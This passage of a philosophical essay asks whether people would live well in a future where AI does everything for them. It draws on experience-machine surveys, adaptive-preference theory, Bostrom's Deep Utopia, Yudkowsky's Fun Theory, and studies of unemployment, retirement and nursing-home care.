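Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. He described a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must now settle in one or the other, and he will forget having chosen. When asked which would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anybody else, about 55 per cent of respondents said the machine. Weijers thought that once the question was reasonably fair, the answers gave no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

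*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a conference talk, breaks down the shift of about 40 percentage points from Nozick's scenario to this one. Removing distractions accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and dividing the stranger's past evenly for another 12. Neutralising the status quo therefore seems to account for less than a third of the shift.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, found a different problem. Boris has much more fun in the machine, so people could choose it for him while believing that reality is good for him too, just not good enough to make up for the lost pleasure. Rowland ran the test again with 81 people recruited online and made the two lives equally happy. Seventy-three of them chose reality for Boris. A hedonist would want to say that the two lives were equally good, and the test did not offer that answer,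 but only one of the 73 indicated in their written explanation that it made no difference.

When the two lives are equally pleasant, though, choosing the real one means giving up no pleasure, so almost anyone who sees a chance that reality matters will choose it. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) discuss this as the "freebie problem" in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*. Even a person who was 95 per cent sure of hedonism would pick the real life for Boris. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much. The mixed answers to the other versions suggest that many people would give it up for enough pleasure. Stevenson (2018) says in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists have gone further and claimed that there is no widespread intuition against their theory.

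Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with an "experience pill" that would make people feel just as good. Only 29 per cent of their participants would enter the machine, but 53 per cent would take the pill. A pill is more familiar than a tank, which probably explains part of the difference. People who take the pill can also still see and act on the world around them, although their feelings no longer fit what they see, as with soma in *Brave New World*. Far more participants, 89 per cent, would take a pill that improved their general functioning instead of only making them feel better.

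Relationships seem to explain much of reality's appeal. In work that Weijers presented in 2018, 42 per cent of 140 Americans thought they should accept a permanent place in a solitary experience machine. Acceptance rose to 68 per cent among another 101 people, who were told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and were out of reach. These were early results from a talk, but they weaken the experience machine as an argument against the ship, because Ruth still has her real family and friends.

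### The reversal test

Status quo bias could also distort what readers think of the ship, since they may dislike it mainly because it is so different from home. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to check for this bias in *The Reversal Test*. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence, and also bad to reduce it, they must believe that the present amount is close to the best possible, and they should explain why it happens to be. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *Reversal test*, gives the example of lifespan. Anyone who thinks that much longer lives would be bad should either welcome shorter ones or explain why eighty years is about right.

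Bostrom and Ord used the test to defend technology that would make people cleverer. In Ruth's case, the test applies to how much of the work of staying alive machines do for people. A visitor who thinks the ship does too much could consider whether people would live better if machines did less than they do today, so that people carried their own water and washed their sheets by hand. Most visitors would not want that. They would then have to explain why the right amount of help is roughly what they grew up with, when their great-grandparents had far less and presumably also thought it was about right.

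The visitor could give good answers to this challenge. One is that the best amount is somewhat more than people have today but less than everything, which does not favour the status quo. Another is that the end of the scale is special, because each earlier machine freed people to do something else that somebody needed, but on the ship a machine could supply anything that anyone needs from Ruth. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the challenge. Their test only moves the burden of proof onto whoever wants things to stay the same.

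The same test applies to Ruth. She would turn down a farm on a green Earth, but she might also turn down an even more attentive ship, where robots chose her friends. If so, her refusal to leave supports the ship about as weakly as the visitor's refusal to board counts against it.

### Whether contentment is evidence

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster built his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) around this kind of adaptive preference, which people form by adjusting to having few options. In his account, people adjust without noticing, and this relieves their frustration. He contrasted it with deliberately trying to want only what one can have, as the Stoics recommended, which he thought was compatible with autonomy. Elster was criticizing utilitarians for judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants.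 By that standard, a society that deprives people for long enough can be judged good if they come to want only what is available.

The Indian economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He argued that beggars, landless labourers and wives dominated by their husbands learn to take pleasure in small mercies, because hoping for more would hurt. He cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one in forty widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen concluded that one should look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and not just at how satisfied they are.

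In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who worked with Sen, described Jayamma, a woman who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Men there could move up to better-paid work and women could not, but Jayamma did not see this as a reason to complain. Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, something Sen never wanted to do. It includes health, imagination, friendship, play, practical reason, and control over one's political and material environment. People can have a capability without using it. Somebody who is fasting, unlike somebody who is starving, can eat but chooses not to.

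By Nussbaum's standard, a passenger who can walk but likes her hover chair is much better off than John, who falls out of his and cannot get up. Ruth has most of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list. The clearest doubt is whether she has control over her environment, because the captain can overrule the autopilot and she cannot.

Her contentment does not look much like the fox's. She did not start out wanting to live on Earth and then talk herself out of it, and she has more food, medicine and free time than the visitor who pities her. Her preferences look adaptive only for things that are scarce on board, such as useful work. If she once wanted to be useful and lost interest because the machines left nothing useful to do, that would be sour grapes in Elster's sense. If the AI instead decided what she would want when it brought her up, the case would be different, because she would not have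 done the adjusting herself.

A defender of the ship can point out that everyone's wants come from somewhere. The visitor's admiration for hard work may be an adaptation too, since people who have to work are better off admiring it. Having a cause does not make a preference worthless, but it would help to know whether the preference survives when the cause changes. Ruth's contentment would be better evidence if she had spent a few years on Earth and come back, or if children who grew up on farms tended to prefer the ship once they had tried it. A fortnight on a farm would prove little, because anyone new to farm work would probably hate it at first. Her contentment with the ship would also be more convincing if she complained about other things, such as the food or her neighbours, instead of being delighted with everything.

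Her contentment is therefore good evidence of how her life feels, but much weaker evidence of what it lacks. That is enough for hedonists, who think how good a life is depends only on how it feels.

Many people find this line of questioning offensive. Ruth is an adult who knows her own life, and a stranger proposes to disregard what she says about it because of where she grew up. Critics have accused Nussbaum of treating poor women this way, as dupes who cannot speak for themselves. She replies, in part, that capabilities give people options without forcing anyone to take them up. The visitor can likewise think that Ruth is missing out, tell her so, offer her a trip to Earth, and leave her alone if she declines. Taking away her chair for her own good would be paternalism, like that of Williamson's humanoids, who also thought they knew better than the people they served.

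The AI can respect Ruth's preferences, but it can't use the same rule to decide how to raise her children, who have no preferences yet. Many different upbringings would leave them content, including the conditioning in Huxley's *Brave New World*. Whoever chooses among these upbringings needs some idea of a good life besides contentment. Promising to give the children whatever they turn out to want doesn't avoid the choice, because their upbringing will shape what they want.

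### Why the ship is not the machine

Life on the ship differs from life in Nozick's tank, though critics of comfortable futures sometimes write as if the passengers might as well be in the tank. There, Ruth would have the experience of a friend, but nobody would like her or remember her birthday. On the ship, her friend can get bored with her, surprise her or need comforting at three in the morning. She can be kind to him or let him down, so there is a fact about what sort of person she is. She is also right about where she is and who is with her, and their conversation over dinner is real even though machines cooked the meal. A hedonist would see no difference in value between the two lives if they felt the same, but a list theorist would find knowledge and friendship only on the ship.

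Some passengers' lives resemble life in Nozick's tank more than Ruth's does. One might talk only to artificial companions that feel nothing and agree with everything he says. Another might have real friends but share false beliefs about the world with them, like the group preparing for the cancelled return. Nozick considered a shared illusion of this kind, in which everyone floats in the same tank, and found it less objectionable than a solitary one, but still objectionable.

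Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which brings about in the real world any result that its user would have brought about. It deceives nobody, but he still found it disturbing, because it lives people's lives for them. The ship is a lot like the result machine. When Ruth's friend falls ill, the ship cures him before she has finished asking. He really is well again, and she really did care, but she played no part in his recovery.

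## What would be left to do if AI did everything better?

Missing one chance to nurse a friend hardly spoils Ruth's life, but a carer as capable as the ship might leave her nothing useful to do. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" condition, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He wrote the book as a week of imaginary lectures by an older version of himself. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) warns that the book tries out ideas and hedges on several key questions instead of defending one thesis.

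### From no jobs to no chores

Bostrom begins with what he calls shallow redundancy, in which machines do practically every job better and more cheaply than people, so employers stop hiring people. In *The path to utopia*, a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg (2024), he said that some people would still want more money, since only one billionaire can own the longest yacht in the world, however rich the others get. But wanting more money would not help them earn it if nobody was hiring. A few jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. In a later interview with Johnathan Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he suggested priests, prostitutes and politicians.

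He thinks people could live well without jobs if schools and customs prepared them for it. According to Hammerton, he considers the loss of work a relatively superficial problem and wants a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy art, nature, sport, games and conversation.

Without a job, Ruth could still keep fit, study Portuguese or redecorate her cabin. But people do these things partly for the results, and in deep redundancy machines supply those too. Tiny robots could condition her muscles while she slept, and an AI could edit Portuguese directly into her brain. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, notes that many activities people think they value for their own sake have a large practical component, and lose their appeal once they stop being useful. Even parents might become redundant. Bostrom writes that if a machine could bring up a child better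 than any human, you would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting" (quoted in Cuthbertson, *AI and the meaning of life*).

Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. People get up because they have to be somewhere, and brush their teeth to keep them from rotting. He told Greenberg that he doesn't know whether people without such necessities would find another structure or turn into contented "pleasure blobs".

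Deep redundancy requires much more than clever software. To install Portuguese in Ruth's brain, a machine would have to read the state of billions or perhaps trillions of synapses, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging her memories or personality. Bostrom told Bi that this looks like a task for a mature superintelligence, and that until one exists people will have to learn by reading, thinking and talking. So Ruth might live for a long time in a world without jobs and still have to do her own sit-ups. Hammerton expects many readers to consider the deeper problem a low priority for that reason. Bostrom answers that extreme cases work like a particle accelerator, breaking human values into parts that are hard to see separately in ordinary life.

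Wanting something to happen is different from wanting to do it yourself. A machine can take over any goal where it doesn't matter who achieves it, such as having music in the cabin. But if Ruth wants to play the piano herself, a machine can't do that for her. How much deep redundancy would take from people therefore depends on how many of their goals a machine could take over.

### Ruth learns a sonata

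Bostrom offers what he calls five rings of defence against futility: pleasure, the texture of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose, and social and cultural ties. Suppose Ruth is thinking of learning a Schubert sonata. The ship can play it better than any pianist who ever lived, and can now also install the skill overnight. Each ring gives her something different.

If Ruth only wants pleasure, she doesn't need the piano, because the ship could make her happier by acting directly on her brain. Bostrom told Greenberg that raw pleasure might be the most important single good in utopia, and that people who sneer at it could easily change their minds if they experienced it. He also sees its limits, and discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) who has rewired himself to adore making wooden furniture legs and has made well over a hundred thousand of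 them. The man never feels bored, even though his life is extremely boring. Ruth could become like him if the ship made her ecstatic about playing one scale.

The texture of experience is what a person takes pleasure in. Ruth could listen to the sonata with the ear of a great musician and be moved by a change of key that she would once have missed. In his *Book Review* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that scholars already spend their lives appreciating great works, and nobody thinks their lives meaningless. This kind of appreciation is still passive, though, since Ruth only listens.

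She might also play for the sake of playing, as people go for walks without needing to get anywhere. This gives her a reason to sit down at the keyboard but much less reason to practise, because the ship could install the skill tonight and she could start enjoying it tomorrow.

For that she needs an artificial purpose. She decides to learn the sonata by spring through ordinary practice, without help from the ship's surgeons. Bostrom's example is golf, where players want to get the ball into eighteen holes, but only by hitting it with a club. Ruth has made the method part of her goal, so the ship can no longer achieve it for her. She can also fail, which she could not do while she was only enjoying herself.

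Then her friend asks her to play at his birthday party. He has heard perfect performances all his life, and he wants to hear Ruth play something she has worked on. Greenberg compares this to a wedding speech, which can disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it is. Bostrom thinks many purposes could survive this way, because people care what others want and sometimes want a particular person to do a particular thing. Traditions are similar, because people would not have kept a tradition going if robots said the prayers and lit the candles.

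Alexander finds Bostrom's version of this a little gimmicky. One person could promise to be miserable unless another climbs Everest. The climb would then make a real difference, but only because somebody had deliberately created a problem for it to solve. Ruth's case seems better because her friend didn't make up his wish just to keep her busy. He likes hearing her play, and would have liked it even if she had plenty of other things to do.

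These defences also have to last a very long time. *31 Laws of Fun*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, advises anyone imagining a utopia to picture a typical day for someone who has got used to it, because the first good news always sounds wonderful. After two hundred years, Ruth may have learned everything by Schubert. Bostrom suggests that some pleasures, such as a cup of tea, hardly wear out, and he told Bi that people might ration their ignorance by saving a few mysteries for later. He also hopes for what he calls quiet values, which are reasons to do things that people barely notice at present because urgent needs take up their attention. Such values may well exist, but nobody can check until the urgent needs have gone.

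### Games and pretence

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that games are what would be left to do in utopia. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his fuller account, players pursue a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and the players accept those rules because they make the game possible. By this definition, Ruth's plan to learn the sonata without surgery is close to a game, and so is carpentry in a world where anyone can have a house by asking for one.

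An unnecessary obstacle can still take real skill to overcome. Ruth struggles with a difficult passage for a month, though she could end the difficulty at any moment by asking the ship, and someone might object that such struggles are pretence. Alexander answers by comparing them to climbing Everest. A climber could take a helicopter, which everybody agrees would be cheating, but having that option does not make the climb any less hard or the climber any less proud. People also play chess, although a phone can beat the world champion.

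Some people do stop caring when a machine overtakes them. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired in 2019, three years after losing to the program AlphaGo, saying that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He had spent his life trying to be the best, and a machine can make that goal unreachable. Amodei's point about not being the best applies to ordinary players, who can go on as before, so the harm may fall mostly on the few people who are now outstanding at something.

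At the end of Suits's book, his Grasshopper worries that most people could not bear a life of playing games, because they need to believe they are doing something useful. A kind ruler might then be tempted to let them think their work is necessary, much as Huxley's Controllers do with their workers. In "Games and the Good" (2006), Thomas Hurka defended Suits by arguing that difficult achievements are good in themselves, but he thought an equally difficult activity with a valuable goal is better. If he is right, Ruth gains something from the sonata but would have gained more from an equally hard struggle to cure her friend.

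Sport might also become less interesting if people understood it completely. Alexander imagines weightlifters who can type their genes and training plan into a computer and learn exactly how much they will lift next year. The winner would be whoever had the right genes and never missed a session. Team games would keep some uncertainty, since nobody could predict every gust of wind. But if people could also redesign their bodies, they would have to agree on which changes count as cheating, and he suspects that sporting talent would then mostly consist of arguing about the rules. This is a good objection to competitive sport, but it applies less to Ruth. She can ask the ship not to tell her how well she will play by spring, and her friend's enjoyment does not depend on the forecast.

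John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of technology, asked in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) what people should do once machines can do most things better. In his cyborg utopia, people merge with technology to keep up, so that they can go on discovering and deciding things that matter. In his virtual utopia, they stop competing with machines and devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits. He calls this utopia virtual because little outside these activities depends on them, so it could include playing a wooden piano as well as computer-generated games.

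Danaher prefers the virtual utopia. He thinks that upgrading people could prolong the competitive working life he wants them to escape, and that games give them room to develop skill and good character and to live in many different ways. The appeal of the cyborg utopia is that Ruth could be useful again. She might be upgraded to navigate the ship, for example, if she were willing to change that much. But a machine with no human part would probably navigate even better, and passengers who chose to stay as they were would fall further behind. The virtual utopia is easier to bring about, but it would not make people needed again.

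### Does a meaningful life have to make a difference?

Many people would accept a life of games and still complain that it lacked meaning. The American philosopher Susan Wolf, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), argued that meaning comes from loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way. A person therefore gets little meaning from valuable work that bores and alienates them, or from doing nothing but Sudoku all day, however much they love it.

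Ruth does fairly well on Wolf's account, because she loves the sonata, it deserves her love, and she engages with it by learning to play it. The man with the furniture legs does much worse, because his rewired brain makes him love something that doesn't deserve it. Wolf's account would also separate good artificial purposes from bad ones. If Ruth counted the rivets in her cabin by touch, she would be overcoming an unnecessary obstacle, but she would get little meaning from it, however much she enjoyed it.

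Thaddeus Metz, another philosopher of meaning, sets a stricter test, which requires people to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value in the world. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would fail this test. If machines produce all the value, people can't meet the requirement. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate the good, and would have better opportunities to do so in utopia than they do now. He also offers his own theory, on which a life gets meaning from a purpose that takes up much of it and reaches beyond the person's everyday concerns. Producing good is one way to have such a purpose, but there are others.

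Hammerton grants that this theory is plausible but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals or explain how to weigh meaning against other goods. Bostrom suggests that immense pleasure and beauty could make up for a lack of meaning, but without some way to compare these goods, nobody can tell whether they would.

Bostrom may have conceded too much to Metz, though. Ruth's performance gives her friend something the ship could not have given him, so she has produced a little value. She can't produce the large, impersonal goods, such as a vaccine, that people usually cite as examples of what makes a life meaningful, but most people today don't produce those either. Whether her life is short of meaning depends on how much a person must contribute.

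### The extra lion

Yudkowsky worried less about how much people contribute than about whether they share the story with someone far more powerful. His essays on what he called Fun Theory, the study of what would make a future worth living in, include *The Uses of Fun (Theory)* (2009) and "Amputation of Destiny" (December 2008), which compares the Culture with C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children go to Narnia and fight the White Witch, but the great lion Aslan could have led the armies without them, and he is the one who beats her. Yudkowsky thought the story would be better without Aslan, and that the Culture had the same problem with its Minds, which are kind but do not need the humans, even though "the humans need to be needed".

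He objected to sharing a playing field with cleverer beings. He thought it likely that the universe already contains minds far greater than his, but they didn't bother him because they are somewhere else. He asked his readers whether they would prefer life in the Culture or a life with the same health, wealth, longevity and freedom but no Minds to take over the role of main character. If they preferred to do without the Minds, then the Minds were at best a drawback worth accepting.

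He thought that giving people small parts to play would not solve the problem if a Mind could do the same work better in an instant. He suggested either keeping superintelligences out of people's way or creating people with no emotional need to be needed. He also hoped that humans would gradually grow into greater minds themselves, which puts him nearer to Danaher's cyborg utopia than to the virtual one. He wanted the first superintelligence to have no experiences, partly so that it would not be a person who could take over the leading role.

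Some readers replied that Yudkowsky was only reporting his own taste, and one said they would happily live in the Culture while he lived somewhere else. They are partly right, because many people have never wanted to be main characters. A nurse or a gardener can live well in a country that other people run. But Yudkowsky's worry doesn't depend entirely on wanting to be a main character. The nurse makes a difference to her patients, and she would make much less of one if a Mind were always ready to step in.

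Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) tries to identify exactly what this kind of help takes away. Suppose an AI predicts that a man will earn $999,750 by his own efforts and gives him $250 to make sure he has at least a million. He appears to have earned 99.975 per cent of his money. But if the AI had predicted that he would do nothing, it would have given him the whole million. He ends up with a million whether he earns all of it, some of it or none, so his work makes no difference to the result.

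Now suppose the AI gives him a million dollars at the start and leaves him alone. He ends up with $1,999,750, and every dollar he earned has made him a dollar richer. This AI has given him four thousand times as much money and has interfered with his life less. Yudkowsky admits there is something odd about this, because it means a gift of $250 can be harmless or harmful depending on how the giver chose the amount. He thinks people may still reasonably care about the difference, since they want to steer their own lives and not just end up somewhere nice.

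Ruth's ship could make the same mistake with her piano. If it secretly adjusted the instrument so that her recital was bound to succeed, she would have practised for nothing. It could instead give every passenger a good piano and not interfere further, so that how well they played would still depend on practice. Expecting help can also discourage people, as when the child of rich parents never bothers to learn anything. Yudkowsky does not think the AI should prevent this by pretending it won't help.

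He proposes that a superintelligence should improve the rules of the world and otherwise not intervene in people's lives. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough to understand. People can't get an exception to gravity, for example, so they learn how it works and build better aeroplanes. On such a ship, Ruth might never get arthritis, but she would have to learn the sonata herself.

But stable rules sometimes hurt people. If the AI makes no exceptions, a climber who falls into a crevasse is not rescued. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia does not apply, which is Alexander's favorite idea in the book. Someone who wanted real danger could go to a mountain where no machine would rescue them. Alexander asks what should happen if an injured climber there changes his mind and calls for help. People could agree on a safe word beforehand, but then the danger would not be quite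 real. Without one, the AI would have to let him die.

A climber chooses the risk for himself, but Ruth's ill friend has not agreed to stay ill so that she can be useful, and it would be monstrous for the ship to withhold his cure for her sake. Most of the work that people find meaningful today consists of helping others with problems they would rather not have. A benevolent AI can let people keep their own difficulties if they want them, but it can hardly leave others with unwanted problems so that people have someone to help.

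### Raising a child

Relationships may be safe from all this, because nobody can have a friendship on someone else's behalf. Suppose Ruth has a five-year-old daughter, and the ship offers a robot that would be a better parent in every respect. Bostrom told Bi that replacing the parent would still lose something, even if the robot looked exactly like her and nobody ever noticed. There is value in continuing a relationship that already exists between two particular people, and the robot would be a different person, or not a person at all.

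This explains why Ruth should not disappear from her daughter's life, but not how much she should do. She can love her daughter and let the robot treat fevers and teach fractions, just as parents now rely on doctors and schools. If she insists on treating a dangerous fever herself, she is using the child to give herself a purpose. But her daughter wants her mother to read the bedtime story, even if she stumbles, and the robot's better reading is no use to the child. If the robot would do the child slightly more good, Ruth has to weigh that against what the two of them would lose, and it seems reasonable to give up a small benefit for the sake of the relationship. Parents already do this when they keep a child at home who might have learned more at boarding school.

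A relationship can also fade without anyone replacing the people in it, if they come to need each other less. In 2024 a friend told Greenberg that she would still rather talk to him about her problems than to an AI, but that she couldn't say the same of all her friends. Greenberg thinks it matters a great deal whether the listener is conscious. Bostrom suspects that people who grow up with artificial companions might see this concern as a hang-up, and adds that some of the companions might be conscious anyway, and better at friendship than most humans. He isn't recommending this, and understands why people find it repellent. But if Ruth's daughter preferred the robot's company from the start, the argument from existing relationships wouldn't help Ruth much, because the two of them wouldn't have much of a relationship to continue.

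Parenthood would not fill a very long life either. If Ruth lived for a thousand years, bringing up two children would take about 4 per cent of her life. Her other purposes would have to come from friends, neighbours, traditions and playing the piano.

Finally, people who feel that such a life would be too small may be comparing it with a life that hardly anybody has. Alexander points out that most people today make no unique contribution to the world and are just getting by. If a surgeon had become a lawyer instead, the hospital would have hired someone else, and nearly all of her patients would have been fine.

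The comparison is slightly unfair to the surgeon. The hospital could replace her, but only with another person, and if all surgeons stopped work, people would die. She belongs to a group whose work is necessary, and many people take pride in belonging to such a group without believing themselves irreplaceable. If all the ship's passengers stopped work, the machines would carry on and nobody would go hungry. Ruth can still belong to groups that would be missed, such as a family or a choir. The ship can produce perfect singing, but it can't keep the passengers' choir going if they all leave the group. Such groups give their members what the surgeon gets from her profession, except that nobody's survival depends on them.

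## How do people fare today without work or under care?

Nobody has lived on a ship like Ruth's, but many people already live without paid work, and many rely on others to wash and dress them. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in psychology, sociology and economics on people who don't work or don't need to. Its authors work at Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of AI that might put people out of work. They chose the studies by their own judgement and don't claim to have found them all. The review covers groups that researchers usually study separately, and some of these groups do much better than others.

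### Losing a job

When people lose a job and want another, their life satisfaction and mental health fall by more than the lost income can explain, and the damage grows the longer they are out of work. But in some research that Chan and colleagues cite, unemployed people felt about as good over the day as people with jobs, because they spent the time on things they liked better than working. A hedonist who considered only these daily feelings would conclude that unemployment does little harm.

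It is hard to prove that unemployment makes people ill, since ill people are also more likely to lose their jobs. Economists avoid this problem by studying plant closures, where everyone loses their job, healthy or not. In *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, Browning and Heinesen (2011) used Danish records to follow 33,070 men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. They compared them with a much larger group whose workplaces stayed open, weighted to match the first group in age, education, earnings, past illness and many other characteristics.

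The men who lost their jobs were 84 per cent more likely to die in the year of the closure, 36 per cent more likely over the first four years, and 10 per cent more likely over twenty. Chan and colleagues quote similar figures of 79 and 11 per cent, and describe the 11 per cent as the excess twenty years later. But the long-run figure in Browning and Heinesen's working paper covers all twenty years, so it does not show that the men were still dying faster at the end. It does suggest that the early deaths were not all ones that would have happened a few years later anyway.

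These are large increases in a small risk. Before weighting, about 1.4 per cent of the Danish men who lost their jobs died within four years, against 0.9 per cent of the others. In the Netherlands, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) found that a sudden closure raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points. The extra Danish deaths came from heart and circulatory disease, suicide and alcohol, among other causes, but not from cancer, which is roughly what one would expect if stress were to blame. They occurred despite Denmark's generous welfare, but the men had steady full-time careers, so they probably had more to lose than most people.

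The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued in 1981 that a job gives people five things besides pay: a structure for their time, contact with others, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Her critic David Fryer thought the real trouble was lack of money, which stops people from planning their lives. An Australian study tested both ideas on unemployed people and found that financial strain predicted their wellbeing best. Status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. The ship has already freed Ruth from financial strain, the strongest predictor in that study.

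### People who could stop working

In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones, in 2026 dollars. Many people could not afford to retire on $400,000, but the Americans who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or their job was rewarding. In Sweden, many used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or to cut their hours.

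Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that work has value beyond pay, and it probably does. But a lottery winner who quits has to fill her weekdays while her friends are at work, and she might be more willing to quit if they had all won too.

Retirees have usually stopped working for good, and in large American surveys more than 90 per cent of them are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, wellbeing hardly changed for about 70 per cent, dipped and then recovered for about 25 per cent, and steadily improved for about 5 per cent, often people leaving unhappy jobs. No group got permanently worse, although the study included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring. Retirement seems to speed up the decline of memory and thinking, and on average it slightly lowers people's sense of purpose, though those who leave hard jobs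 with little freedom often gain purpose.

Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel they were forced out by illness, a layoff or the need to care for someone. They report worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for differences in health, income and type of job. A study of mothers similarly found that their wellbeing depended most on whether they had the arrangement they wanted. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than those who worked only for the money and would rather have been at home. People who get what they want may differ from others in many ways that researchers can't fully measure, but the pattern appears in several countries and kinds of household.

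A woman who chooses to stay at home still runs the risks of depending on her husband's income. Women with their own earnings are more likely to leave an unhappy marriage and no more likely to leave a happy one, which suggests that some wives without earnings stay because they can't afford to go. Among couples who divorce after the age of 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and the man's by 21 per cent. Husbands who rely entirely on their wives' income are also more distressed than husbands who earn about half of the couple's income. A wife in a good marriage might never notice that she couldn't leave, and a survey of her happiness would not show it.

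The Gulf states have tried something similar with whole populations. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. The jobs were secure and light, and paid better than private ones. Public employees across the Arab countries report being happier than private employees, and many young people in the Gulf would rather wait for a government post than take a private job. This suggests that people can be content with rather little work, though it doesn't show that they can do without it, since these citizens have jobs. The future Sam Altman describes, in which people have jobs that look fake to us, may therefore be less strange than it sounds.

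The arrangement depended on oil. After the price crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private-sector jobs, but many would not work for the wages offered. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities, and people who depend on state support have little power to bargain over such cuts. When the public objected, the authorities often responded with repression.

### Retiring from unemployment

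Some people stop being unemployed without finding a job, by reaching retirement age. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed 696 Germans who had been unemployed for at least two years when they retired. Their average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among about two thousand people who retired from a job, it barely changed, from 7.17 to 7.16, even though retirement must have changed their days much more than it changed those of the unemployed.

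The rise of a third of a point is larger than the gain from getting married, which is about 0.2 points according to the same economists' VoxEU article, *How retiring makes unemployed happier*. The Germans' household income, adjusted for household size, went up by 6.2 per cent on average, so money may explain a little of the gain, although Chan and colleagues describe the new retirees as having essentially the same income and routine as before. But after allowing for changes in income, health and family, men who retired from long-term unemployment gained about 0.4 points more than men who retired from work. Women who had not been unemployed earlier in their lives gained almost nothing.

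To explain the rise, Hetschko and colleagues used a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who divide a person's wellbeing, or "utility", into two parts. One part comes from goods, services and free time. The other, identity utility, comes from living up to what is expected of the social group one belongs to. People of working age are expected to have a job, and retired people are not. The theory therefore predicts that:

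- somebody who goes from a job to retirement meets the expectation both before and after, so identity utility stays the same;
- somebody who goes from unemployment to retirement fails to meet it before and meets it after, so identity utility rises.

An unemployed man of 62 who retires can therefore stop counting as a failure and become respectable overnight, without doing anything differently. VoxEU reports that the new retirees returned to the level of satisfaction they had reported before becoming unemployed. The economists infer that lost identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment.

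That may be too strong. Retiring also ends the strain of applying for jobs and being turned down, and men who had been actively looking for work gained nearly 0.7 points. A pension is also more secure than unemployment benefit, and pensioners don't have to tell a job centre how they spend their time. Hetschko and colleagues counted only people who said they did not intend to work again. This excludes people who were pushed into retirement but still wanted a job, so the gain for unemployed people in general is probably smaller.

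But other evidence also points to social expectations. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent once people passed their country's early retirement age, without a significant increase in benefits or social activity. A review of 29 studies found that unemployment hurts more in countries where people feel more strongly that everyone should work. In Britain it hurts less if one's partner is also out of work, or if many people of the same sex in the region are. Men usually suffer more than women, perhaps because others judge them more by their jobs. This might also explain why some of the German women gained so little from retiring.

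### Being looked after

Most retirees still run their own homes. In nursing homes, other people do nearly everything for the residents, as they do for Ruth. In the 1970s, psychologists began running experiments to test whether this helped make residents so frail.

*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, reports the best-known experiment, which involved 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. Langer and Rodin chose floors with similar residents and randomly assigned each floor a treatment, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. The home's administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves and could decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. She offered them a plant to look after and let them choose which night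 to see a film. On the second floor, she stressed that it was the staff's job to care for residents. They also got plants, but nurses watered them, and the staff chose the film night.

Three weeks later, researchers concluded that 93 per cent of the residents on the fourth floor had improved overall, while 71 per cent of those on the second had become more debilitated. Rodin and Langer reported in 1977 that, after eighteen months, 7 of the 47 people on the fourth floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second. They called the difference highly significant, but published a correction the following year because they had miscalculated the statistic. The corrected result fell short of the usual threshold for significance, because a gap that large would appear by chance almost one time in ten even if the treatment did nothing.

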